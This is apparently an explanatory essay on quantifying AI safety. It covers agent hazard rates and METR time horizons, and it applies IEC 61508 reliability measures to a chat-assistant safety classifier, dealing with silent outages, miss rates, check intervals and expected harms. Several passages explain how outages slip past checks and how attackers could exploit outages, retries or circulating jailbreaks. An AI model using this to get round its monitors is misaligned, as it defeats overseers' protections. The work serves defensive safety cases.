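If a = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 per hour, again as invented figures, a one-hour task fails with probability 0.011 and a 100-hour task with probability 0.104. Divided by task length, these are 0.011 and 0.001 per hour. An hourly rate estimated only from one-hour tasks would therefore overestimate the risk of long tasks about tenfold, and one estimated only from 100-hour tasks would underestimate the risk of short tasks by a similar factor.

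Measurements at two task lengths are enough to separate a from λ if the formula holds. The negative logarithm of the success probability is −ln(1 − a) + λt, which is linear in t. In the example, it rises from 0.011 at one hour to 0.110 at 100 hours, so the slope λ is 0.001 per hour, and the value at t = 0 gives a. A measurement at a third length would show whether the points fall on a straight line. If they don't, the hazard rate changes during the task or the longer tasks differ from the shorter ones in some other way.

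The expected number of failures also depends on how an operator divides up the work. A thousand agent-hours spent on one-hour tasks would lead to 11 expected failures, while the same hours spent on ten 100-hour tasks would lead to about one. A safety case for such an agent therefore needs forecasts of both the number of tasks and the total hours.

### The half-life of an AI agent

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. Failure means not completing the task, so an agent that gives up harmlessly fails, while one that deletes someone's files on the way to a correct result may pass. The data measure helpfulness, and they matter for safety mainly because they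 are the largest public test of whether agents have a constant hazard rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would take to do the task. Under this model, the agent's success rate declines exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time. Ord suggested that this happens because long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

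The model makes a prediction that anyone can check. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The best agent in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. Later agents have mostly moved further from the prediction:

| Agent and test suite | 50% horizon (minutes) | Predicted 80% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
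|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5, original | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | 289 | 93 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, enlarged | 218 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged | 294 | 95 | 52 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, enlarged | 465 | 150 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged | 664 | 214 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2, enlarged | 1,029 | 331 | 129 |

The first three rows use METR's own estimates. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes the pair for GPT-5 from METR's report. The other five rows follow from curves that Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted to METR's data for its enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1. His method differs from METR's, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

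All eight 80% horizons fall short of the prediction, but the size of the gap is uncertain. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons (2026) explains that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because METR reads both horizons from one two-parameter S-shaped curve fitted to all the results. An agent that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. The results for the best agents also depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could change a horizon considerably. The estimates also depend on the analysis. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, Ruiqi Zhao's fit gives a 50% horizon of 132 minutes, less than half of METR's figure, and an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.25 instead of 0.09.

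OpenAI's research tasks also fit the half-life model badly. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which predicts about 21% for the longer tasks. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, and the model predicts about 5% for the longer tasks. In both months success declined more slowly with length than the model predicts, although researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may give agents only the more suitable long ones.

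Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)^k). The parameter s sets the time scale, and the hazard rate falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6. At that value, the 80% horizon would be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original figures. This is closer to the 27 minutes in the table, but Ord still finds the results for Claude Opus 4.5 puzzling and suspects noise.

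### Mixed difficulty can imitate a falling hazard

A falling hazard rate for a whole set of tasks doesn't show that any single task gets safer as it goes on. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a constant hazard rate of 1 per hour, and half are easy, with a constant rate of 0.1 per hour (invented figures). At the start the average hazard rate is 0.55 per hour. After five hours nearly all the agents on hard tasks have failed, so the average among the survivors has fallen by four fifths, to about 0.11, even though the rate for each task is unchanged.

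METR's results show that tasks of the same length differ greatly. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task followed the half-life model with GPT-5's horizon, METR's usual six runs per task would all end the same way on at most about 7% of these tasks.

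The newest tasks may add to the differences. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended work. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A model that lacks the judgement for a task will fail it however short it is, which looks more like a large *a* in the mixed formula than a hazard per hour.

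A chance *a* of failing at the start could produce the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 by itself. If the hazard rate were constant afterwards, *a* would have to be about 16% to reduce the 80% horizon from 93 to 27 minutes. The agent would then fail about one in six of even the shortest tasks, which seems implausible for tasks that take a person a minute or two.

Ruiqi Zhao proves that curves of the kind METR fits cannot be used to determine whether the hazard rate stays constant during a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in six of the eight rows above, the curve could have come from tasks with different but constant hazard rates, or from tasks whose hazard rates rise or, within limits, fall.

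He learns more by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If a task has a constant hazard rate λ, two independent runs of length t both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), the same as one run of a task twice as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so both runs in a pair should succeed as often as a single run at double the length. If the hazard rate falls during tasks, pairs should match single runs at more than double the length, and if it rises, at less than double. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite, the estimate was only 1.28 times the length, which suggests a rising hazard rate.

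Nine of the ten leading models on the enlarged suite showed the same pattern clearly enough to exclude a constant rate under Ruiqi Zhao's assumptions. But when he kept only tasks whose times came from human attempts, none of the ten did. His method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that runs of one task are independent. Technical problems shared within a batch of runs would make the hazard rate seem to rise when it does not. Even if the result is correct, the cause may be that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time. Distinguishing this from a rising hazard rate would require testing the same task cut off at several lengths.

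The choice of model matters most for rare failures. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the kind of curve METR uses, and the data do not show which is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even a 1% failure rate would be far too high for most dangerous actions. An operator who wants to know whether an agent becomes more dangerous late in a run would have to record unsafe actions directly, the hours since the start of each task, and the number of agents still running at that point.

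## When the safeguard is down and when it is wrong

A classifier that screens messages to a chat assistant can let a dangerous one through because it is down, or because it is running but misclassifies the message as harmless. Downtime adds up over time, while misclassifications add up with the number of messages, so one safeguard needs both a per-time and a per-request measure. Yet engineers use "probability of failure on demand" for both. In this section, a request is a single message, and p is the probability that a working safeguard misses a dangerous message.

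### Two meanings of one phrase

IEC 61508 defines the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg) as a safety system's mean unavailability to perform its function when a demand occurs. Unavailability, U, is the fraction of time a safeguard cannot act at all. A typical case is a shutdown valve that has rusted open. The fault does no harm while the plant runs normally, so nobody notices it until someone tests the valve or an emergency requires it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, call the words "on demand" slightly misleading because PFDavg does not depend on how often demands arrive. A valve that is stuck 1% of the time has a PFDavg of 1% whether emergencies come every week or once a decade.

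For software, the phrase usually means the share of demands on which a working program gives the wrong result. In *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, Ladkin shows with an idealised case that the two quantities differ. If demands are so far apart that the program always resets before the next one, it is ready for every demand. Its unavailability is therefore zero and, by the standard's definition, so is its PFDavg. But p is not zero, because an error in the program can still make it fail on some inputs. A classifier that ran all year without interruption and missed one of 100 dangerous messages would have a U of zero and an observed miss rate of 1%.

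Ladkin goes further in *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* and derives that wrong results contribute nothing to PFDavg. He averages failures over time. Since demands occupy only isolated instants, the wrong results add up to zero time, and only the downtime remains. However, he counts wrong results only when there is a demand, but counts downtime whether or not there is one. If he counted downtime only when there is a demand, it would also come to zero. The derivation therefore shows that wrong results shouldn't be measured as a share of time, but not that they are irrelevant to whether a demand fails.

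The standard's notes are broader than its definition. According to one note, two kinds of failure contribute to PFDavg. The first is dangerous failures that have gone undetected since the last proof test, a periodic check that the system works. The second is "genuine on demand failures", which the demand itself causes, such as a valve stem snapping as the valve closes. The first kind depends on time and the second only on the number of demands. According to another note, tests cannot detect the second kind, so engineers have to identify these failures separately and include them in the calculation.

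A wrong verdict from a classifier is closer to the second kind, although the classifier doesn't break when it makes one. A safety case has to count both downtime and wrong verdicts, whatever the total is called. A figure of 1 in 1,000 from a hardware supplier may consist entirely of downtime, while the same figure from a model evaluation consists entirely of wrong verdicts.

### Low-demand, high-demand and continuous mode

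IEC 61508 uses one of its two measures, depending on how often a safety function has to act. In low-demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come at most once a year. In high-demand mode, it also acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, give shutdown systems in the process industry as an example of low-demand mode and railway signals as an example of continuous mode. Engineers want to know the chance that a shutdown system is in a failed state when a demand arrives. If a railway signal fails, an accident may follow directly, so they want to know how often it fails.

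The standard's targets for the four safety integrity levels are easier to picture as downtime per year and as average time between failures:

| Level | Low-demand mode: PFDavg | The same as downtime per year | High-demand or continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour | The same as time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 5 to 53 minutes | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
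| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 53 minutes to 9 hours | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 9 to 88 hours | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 88 to 876 hours | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

The lower limits are meant to stop anyone from claiming that a SIL 4 function fails less than once per 100,000 demands or per billion operating hours. Ladkin points out that, read literally, they would require the function to fail occasionally.

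Each SIL's limits per hour are 10,000 times smaller than its limits per demand. A function that has to act once every 10,000 hours (a little over a year) and fails on one demand in 1,000 therefore fails 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 by either measure. A dividing line near one demand a year is convenient for this reason, but a safeguard's behaviour does not change abruptly there. Lundteigen and Rausand question both the line and the change of measure, since the low-demand measure also works for part of the high-demand range.

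A popular chat assistant may receive dangerous messages every hour, which would put its classifier in high-demand mode. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, allows either measure in this mode. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) points out that the standard gives no guidance on how to choose between them. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 also classed a function as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as proof tests. The reasoning was that a test reduces the risk only if it is likely to find a fault before the next demand occurs.

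### The length of a silent outage

Suppose a classifier goes down silently at a constant rate of λ outages per hour, and its operator checks it every τ (tau) hours. Each check finds any outage, and the operator restores the classifier at once. The chance that it is down t hours after the last check is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance climbs from zero just after a check to about λτ just before the next one, then drops back to zero, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. The average height of a tooth is the unavailability:

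U ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The result also follows without calculus. An outage begins in a given interval with probability λτ, and on average it begins halfway through and so lasts for half the interval.

With one outage a year and a check every four hours (invented figures), λ is 1/8,760 per hour and U is 4/(2 × 8,760), or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is two hours of downtime a year. The approximation overstates the downtime when the interval between checks is long. With one check a year, it gives 50%, while the exact average of 1 − e^(−λt) over the year is 37%.

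Repairs add to the downtime. If restoring the classifier takes R hours on average and the assistant keeps answering in the meantime, the total becomes:

U ≈ λ(τ/2 + R)

Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the unknown unavailability before anyone notices a fault from the known unavailability during a repair. In their example, a safety valve in a subsea well fails 8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Engineers test it every six months, and a repair takes a month because they have to hire a rig. The known unavailability is 0.0058. By the formula above, the unknown unavailability is 0.0175, about three times as large.

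For a classifier the proportions may be reversed, because it can be tested much more often. Lundteigen and colleagues describe a pressure-relief system that needs a test about every 2,400 hours if it has to act twice a year, and every 244 hours if it has to act 20 times. A risk target ten times stricter would require a test every day in the second case. They consider this unrealistic, partly because testing wears out the equipment. Sending a classifier a test message causes no such wear, so an operator could do it every minute. With one outage a year, the unknown part of U would then be about 10⁻⁶, but an hour's repair would still add 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

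The operator can remove the known part of U by stopping the assistant whenever the classifier is down, but users then get no answers, which is a failure of helpfulness. An automatic stop works only for outages that the system detects, so undetected outages remain in U.

### The chance that a demand gets through

Ladkin recommends treating software on demand as two separate processes. While the software is ready it fails with probability p, and while it is unavailable it fails with probability 1. A dangerous message that arrives at a random moment finds the classifier down with probability U and running with probability 1 − U. The chance that it gets through is therefore:

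U + (1 − U) · p

The table shows the result for a classifier with one silent outage a year and immediate repair. All the figures are invented.

| Time between checks | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.02% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 1 day | 1.14% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| 1 week | 1.95% | 1.06% | 0.97% |

If the classifier misses one dangerous message in 100 while it is running (p = 1%), going from weekly to four-hourly checks nearly halves the chance that a dangerous message gets through, from 1.95% to 1.02%. Checking even more often would hardly help, because the chance cannot fall below 1%. Reducing p to 0.01% would make that chance about 30 times smaller with four-hourly checks, but would only halve it with weekly ones.

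Norway's oil and gas industry uses a similar sum in its PDS method. *On industrial practices and use of the PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2016) describes how engineers add the probability of a "test independent failure" to the unavailability from faults that tests can find. A test independent failure comes from a hidden fault, often in the design, that shows up only in a real demand. The sum omits the factor (1 − U), but this makes little difference when both terms are small. The usual probability of a test independent failure for a single component is 5 × 10⁻⁴, a value Lundteigen calls pragmatic rather than theoretically founded. A developer would have no reason to use this value for a classifier, whose p could be far higher and depends on the messages it receives.

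The formula assumes that outages and demands are unrelated in time. If the classifier tends to crash under heavy traffic, more dangerous messages than average will arrive while it is down. Attackers who notice an outage may also hurry to exploit it. In both cases, U should be the share of demands that arrive while the classifier is down, which can be several times the share of time it is down. The formula also gives only an average over demands. It does not show how many arrive during the same outage, which matters when an outage lasts for hours.

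Traffic can make a safeguard unavailable. Ladkin notes that a program may be unable to accept a new demand while it handles the last one or resets itself. If a single copy of a classifier takes a tenth of a second per message and receives 3,600 messages an hour (again, invented numbers), it is busy for up to 360 seconds of that hour. A service that lets messages skip a busy classifier would leave about a tenth of them unchecked. Ladkin's remedy is to run several copies, and a queue would also work.

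Some failures could belong to either term. If a classifier hangs on a strange message, the developer could count this as a wrong result for that message or as an outage starting at that moment. Ladkin accepts that the boundary depends on the software's design and requirements. For the sum to be correct, the developer has to count every failure exactly once. For example, if evaluators discard test runs in which the classifier timed out, the developer has to include those failures in U.

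### What a periodic check can find

An AI safeguard has no standard proof test, but several checks could serve as one. The simplest is an automatic signal that the classifier's server is still responding. This detects a crash, but not a configuration error that routes messages around the classifier or sends it empty text to judge. A better check is to send a test message, which the classifier should block, through the same path as users' messages. The operator needs to look at the classifier's own verdict, because the assistant may refuse a dangerous question by itself, which would hide that the classifier was down.

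Blocked messages from real users are also evidence that a classifier is working. If it normally blocks ten messages an hour, independently and at a steady rate, the chance of an hour without any is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so such an hour would be a good reason to investigate. Lundteigen and colleagues likewise suggest that, for industrial safety functions that act several times a year, a successful response to a real demand could count alongside the regular tests.

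None of these checks measures p. If the classifier blocks a test message every time, the operator learns that it is running but learns nothing about the dangerous messages it misses. If its verdicts vary at random, it may miss the test message without being down, so the operator should repeat the test before declaring an outage.

Checks can also miss outages. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Availability*, studied Google's office programs, such as Gmail and Drive. They found that automatic test requests work well for simple systems such as networks. But an office program has hundreds of operations, and the work involved depends on the user's data. Even after years of effort, their test requests could not fully represent real use. In one Gmail outage, only operations that opened attachments failed, so a test that opened an email would have passed. Tests could similarly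 miss a classifier outage that affected only uploaded images or only one country.

Even a small gap in the checks can dominate the downtime. Suppose the four-hourly check finds nine tenths of outages, and the rest last until a thorough monthly test, every 730 hours. With one outage a year, the unavailability is:

U ≈ 0.9 × 4/(2 × 8,760) + 0.1 × 730/(2 × 8,760) ≈ 0.0044

This is about 19 times the value for a perfect check. Nearly all of it comes from the tenth of outages that the frequent check misses, so running that check every minute would barely help. A safety case that uses λτ/2 therefore needs evidence of what the check can detect. One way to get this evidence is to switch the classifier off deliberately in several ways and record which ones the check detects.

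### Counting availability by requests or by time

Google's *Embracing Risk* gives two ways to calculate a cloud service's availability, by the share of time it is up or by the share of requests that succeed. An availability of 99.99% allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year under the first measure, or 250 errors on a day with 2.5 million requests under the second. Google prefers the request-based measure for its own services because they run in many places at once, and some part of them is nearly always up.

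Google Cloud's *Concepts in service monitoring* describes both per-request and per-time targets. A request-based target sets the share of requests that must succeed. A windows-based target divides time into intervals and sets the share that must meet some criterion. With one-minute intervals, a 99% target over 30 days requires 42,768 of the 43,200 minutes to meet the criterion.

The same outage can look very different by the two counts. Suppose a service receives 1,900 requests a minute for 12 hours a day and 100 a minute for the other 12, and goes down completely for one hour in a 30-day month. Counted by minutes, the unavailability is 60/43,200, or 0.14%. Counted by requests, it is 0.26% if the outage comes in the busy half of the day and 0.014% if it comes in the quiet half. (These figures are invented.)

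The criterion for a good window also matters. Google Cloud warns that windows can hide bursts of errors, because a minute when every request fails counts the same as a minute with one error too many. Google's agreement with its office-software customers counted a period as downtime if more than 5% of users' requests failed. Hauer and colleagues object that this treats an error rate of 5.1% the same as 99%, and 5% the same as 0.0001%. A service that failed 4% of requests all month would have 100% availability by this criterion, but only 96% if availability were measured by the share of requests that succeeded.

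Counting requests can also mislead, because people and programs behave differently during an outage. The outage looks smaller if users give up and larger if programs keep retrying. Hauer and colleagues traced one apparent collapse in Gmail's availability for a large customer to an outside program that kept trying to copy a few users' oversized mailboxes. Even those users could still read their email. In another case, 1% of users produced 62% of all events, so the share of successful requests mostly reflected the experience of that 1%.

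Their alternative is to add up the minutes each active user finds the service working and divide by the total minutes users are active. A user counts as having no service from a failed request until the next successful one. In a simulation with 10,000 users, the service was down for 15 minutes of an hour, so true availability was 75%. Both the new measure and the share of successful requests came out near 75%, though the new measure varied less from run to run. When users retried failed requests, the share of successful requests fell below 75%, but the new measure did not.

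Retries could distort the figures for an AI safeguard in the opposite direction. Imagine that a classifier is down 1% of the time and never errs when it is running. Attackers arrive at random times and try up to ten times, stopping after one success. An attacker who arrives during an outage sends one dangerous message, and any other attacker sends ten. About 0.1% of dangerous messages would get through, but 1% of attackers would succeed. A safety case concerned with successful attackers should therefore count attackers or attempted attacks instead of messages.

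A cloud provider's availability figure cannot replace p either. Google Cloud's standard measure is successful responses divided by all responses, and a response usually counts as successful if the server returns it without an error code. A classifier that promptly labels a request for nerve agent instructions as harmless has returned a successful response, so it could have perfect availability in a month when it missed every dangerous message.

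## Combining the two through the rate of demands

An analyst who knows how often demands arrive can convert a failure probability into a failure rate. The demand rate, δ (delta), is the expected number of demands per unit of time. If each demand fails with probability p, the expected number of failures per unit of time is:

δ · p

A safeguard that receives 1,000 dangerous messages a year and misses 1% of them lets through ten a year on average. In this section, a request is a single message, and a demand is a dangerous message that the safeguard should block.

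### What the product assumes

Suppose n demands arrive in a year, and each scores 1 if the safeguard fails and 0 if it works. Each demand has an expected score of p, and the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, so the expected number of failures is np. The number of demands differs from year to year, but if p does not change with it, averaging over the possible years gives δ · p expected failures per year, where δ is the expected number of demands per year.

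This calculation does not require failures to be independent. If all 1,000 dangerous messages are copies of one attack with a 1% chance of working, either all of them get through or none do. The expected number that get through is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

The calculation requires p to be averaged over the demands that occur. Suppose half of all days are quiet, with 50 dangerous messages, of which the safeguard misses 0.05%. The other half are busy because a new jailbreak is circulating, and the safeguard misses 0.15% of 150 dangerous messages. (All figures are invented.) The average number of misses a day is (50 × 0.0005 + 150 × 0.0015)/2 = 0.125. Averaging the miss rate over messages gives a p of 0.125%, which yields the same result when multiplied by the average of 100 messages a day. Averaging it over days gives a p of 0.1% and only 0.1 misses a day. Even a p of 0.125% would be too low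 for a year with a larger share of busy days.

One fault can also both create a demand and disable the safeguard. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a support page for industrial customers, therefore limits the formula to systems where the source of the demands is adequately independent of the safeguard. Without that independence, p is higher for the demands that the shared fault causes.

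The chance of at least one failure in a given time depends on δ, p and whether failures cluster. If demands arrive as a Poisson process and fail independently, the failures also form a Poisson process, with rate δ · p, and the chance of at least one in time t is 1 − e^(−δpt). With 0.2 expected failures a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 18%. If the failures always came in groups of ten, there would be 0.02 groups a year and the chance would be 2%.

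The chance of at least one failure in a year cannot exceed the expected number of failures that year, however the failures are grouped, because every year with a failure adds at least one to the count. Here the limit is 20%. So a developer who shows that the expected number of serious accidents is 0.001 a year has also shown that the chance of having any is at most 0.1% a year, without having to prove that the accidents are independent.

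### Adding failures from different sources

The analyst can add expected counts from different sources for the same reason, even if the sources influence each other. The counts must cover the same period and the same kind of harm. Adding missed messages to deleted backups would give a number with no clear meaning, so the analyst must first multiply each expected count by the chance that such an event leads to the harm named in the safety case's top claim.

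Take a company that runs a chat assistant with a classifier as its safeguard, and also uses an agent to maintain its servers. Let h be the chance that a dangerous message leads to serious harm once it gets past the classifier, and let λₐ be the rate at which the agent causes serious harm. The expected number of serious harms per year is:

δ · [U + (1 − U) · p] · h + λₐ

The term in square brackets, taken from the previous section, is the chance that a dangerous message gets through. Each harm must appear only once in the sum. If the agent might switch off the classifier by mistake, for instance, the analyst can count the resulting harm under U or under λₐ, but not both.

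### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The assistant receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. When running, the classifier misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. It also goes down silently once a year. The company checks it every four hours and repairs it immediately if it is down, so U is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, as in the previous section. One in 10,000 dangerous requests that get through leads to serious harm, and the agent causes serious harm 0.001 times a year.

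| Quantity | Calculation | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 365 | 36,500 |
| Missed by the running classifier | 36,500 × 1/1,000 | 36.5 |
| Arriving during an outage | 36,500 × 4/(2 × 8,760) | 8.3 |
| Serious harms through the assistant | (36.5 + 8.3) × 1/10,000 | 0.0045 |
| Serious harms caused by the agent | assumed directly | 0.001 |
| All serious harms | 0.0045 + 0.001 | 0.0055 |

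The second row leaves out the factor (1 − U), which would lower its value by less than 0.01. The total amounts to one serious harm in about 180 years, and the chance of any in a given year is at most 0.55%. The company would meet a limit of 0.01 a year, but improving the classifier would not be enough to meet a limit of 0.0005, because the agent alone exceeds that limit.

The next table shows how the total changes when one input is ten times lower or higher and the others stay the same.

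| Input | Value in the example | Total if ten times lower | Total if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are dangerous | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.046 |
| Chance that the running classifier misses one | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.038 |
| Unavailability of the classifier | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0047 | 0.013 |
| Chance that one leads to serious harm | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.046 |
| Agent's rate of serious harm | 0.001 a year | 0.0046 | 0.014 |

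The share of dangerous requests and the chance of harm have the largest effect, because each multiplies both the misses and the outages. Testing the classifier can't provide either of these inputs. If the classifier missed only 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, outages would become the larger problem, with 8.3 unguarded requests a year compared with 3.65 misses.

Industrial engineers face the same difficulty with the demand rate. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the consultancy exida, warns that engineers have to predict the rate before a plant starts up and cannot check the prediction. If demands are more frequent than they assumed, accidents can exceed the tolerable rate even though the safety system works as designed. An AI developer can look at real traffic after release, but a log of blocked messages omits the dangerous requests that the classifier missed.

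### Many unguarded requests in one outage

The classifier in the example goes down about once a year, for two hours on average, and all 8.3 of the year's unguarded requests arrive during that time. Such an outage is an episode, a stretch of time in which one or many failures may occur from a common cause. Treating 8.3 as the number of separate incidents would therefore overestimate how many there are.

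The rate of outages that let through at least one dangerous request follows from the time left until the next check. An outage starts at a random moment between two checks, so it lasts for a time s that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to τ. If demands form a Poisson process, at least one arrives in that time with probability 1 − e^(−δs). Averaging this over s and multiplying by the rate of outages, λ, gives:

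λ[1 − (1 − e^(−δτ))/(δτ)]

δτ is the expected number of demands between two checks. When it is small, the formula gives approximately λδτ/2, which is the demand rate times the unavailability. When it is large, the formula approaches λ, because nearly every outage lets at least one demand through. In the example, 100 dangerous requests arrive each day, so δτ is 16.7 and the formula gives 0.94 episodes a year.

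With one outage a year and a check every four hours, the two counts diverge as demands become more frequent:

| Dangerous requests per day | Unguarded requests per year | Outages per year with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 0.99 |

The column to use in a safety case depends on how harm arises. If every unguarded request has its own small chance of leading to harm, the middle column is correct, which is why the worked example used it. If a single group of attackers sends all the requests in an outage and needs only one answer, the right-hand column is a better guide. The chance of harm then has to be expressed per outage, and will usually be higher than the chance per request.

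The right-hand column usually applies in a factory. Once a tank has exploded because its shutdown valve was stuck, no further demands reach the valve, so accidents can't be more frequent than valve failures. This is why IEC 61508 uses different measures for rare and frequent demands. When demands are rare, the accident rate is roughly the demand rate times PFDavg, the valve's average unavailability. When demands are frequent, the accident rate is roughly the valve's rate of dangerous failures, which the standard calls PFH.

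### Between rare and frequent demands

The choice between the two measures can decide whether a safety function passes. Lundteigen and colleagues compare them for the pressure-relief system from the previous section, which is allowed at most 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. A mechanical device provides a second layer of protection, and their figures imply that it fails one time in 100. The electronic safety function may therefore fail to act at most 0.01 times a year.

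The PFDavg requirement depends on the demand rate. At two demands a year, the function may be unavailable 0.5% of the time. At 20 demands a year, the limit falls to 0.05%, which raises the required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The PFH limit stays at 0.01 dangerous failures a year however often demands arrive.

The component failure rates in their hypothetical example add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 0.036 a year. By PFH, the function fails the requirement by a factor of more than three, and testing more often doesn't change the PFH of a single set of components. By PFDavg, it passes if engineers test it about 1.8 times between demands. On that schedule, the formula for episodes gives 0.0084 unguarded demands a year if the first unguarded demand reveals the fault. So PFDavg, which gives 0.01, is slightly too high here, and PFH is about four times too high.

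In *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, Hokstad (2014) calls the standard's distinction between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary. He derives an average PFD that changes with the demand rate, assuming that each demand also serves as a test. He also considers the hazard rate, by which he means the rate at which demands arrive while the safety system is in a failed state. He recommends either measure for both low and high demand and would use PFH mainly for continuous mode.

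His assumption makes a large difference when demands are frequent. If the company repaired the classifier as soon as the first dangerous request got through, the 8.3 unguarded requests a year would fall to 0.94. But a chat service may not notice that it has answered a dangerous question, whereas a plant operator will probably notice a valve that failed to close. An AI developer should not count demands as tests unless it can detect the failures.

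*Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) uses a single Markov model for all demand rates. A Markov model describes a system by its possible states, such as working, silently failed and under repair, and by the rates at which it moves between them. Unlike the usual formulas, it can capture the combined effects of tests, false alarms and successful responses to demands. For a single pressure transmitter, the model's results agreed closely at every demand rate with a formula built up from the possible sequences of events. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (Zimmermann and Hildebrandt, 2024) derives a closed-form solution that covers low, medium and high demand.

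Routine demands on a safety system can serve as tests of how it would respond to rare critical ones. *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) gives the example of a blowout preventer, which seals an oil well in an emergency. Drilling crews also use it routinely to hold the drill pipe, so its total demand rate is high even though emergencies are rare. The paper proposes a medium-demand mode, which for subsea equipment runs from roughly once a year to once or twice a month. It keeps PFD as the measure for this mode because PFH would be too conservative.

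But a routine demand tests only part of what an emergency requires. For example, a preventer that can hold a pipe might still leak under pressure.

The length of a demand can also matter. Alizadeh and Sriramula point out in *Impact of Common Cause Failure on Reliability Performance* that a blowout preventer rarely has to close completely, but when it does, it may have to withstand the well's full pressure for hours or even weeks. It is in low-demand mode until it closes and behaves like a high-demand system afterwards. A classifier is in a similar position when an attacker spends an afternoon rewording the same question. If the afternoon counts as one demand, p must be the probability of failure over the whole attack.

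PFH can understate risk. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) simulated a safety system with two channels, either of which can respond to a demand alone. An accident happens only if a demand arrives while both channels are down. The low-demand formula became far too pessimistic as demands grew more frequent. The high-demand formula could be too optimistic in the intermediate range, because it assumes that demands soon reveal a failed channel.

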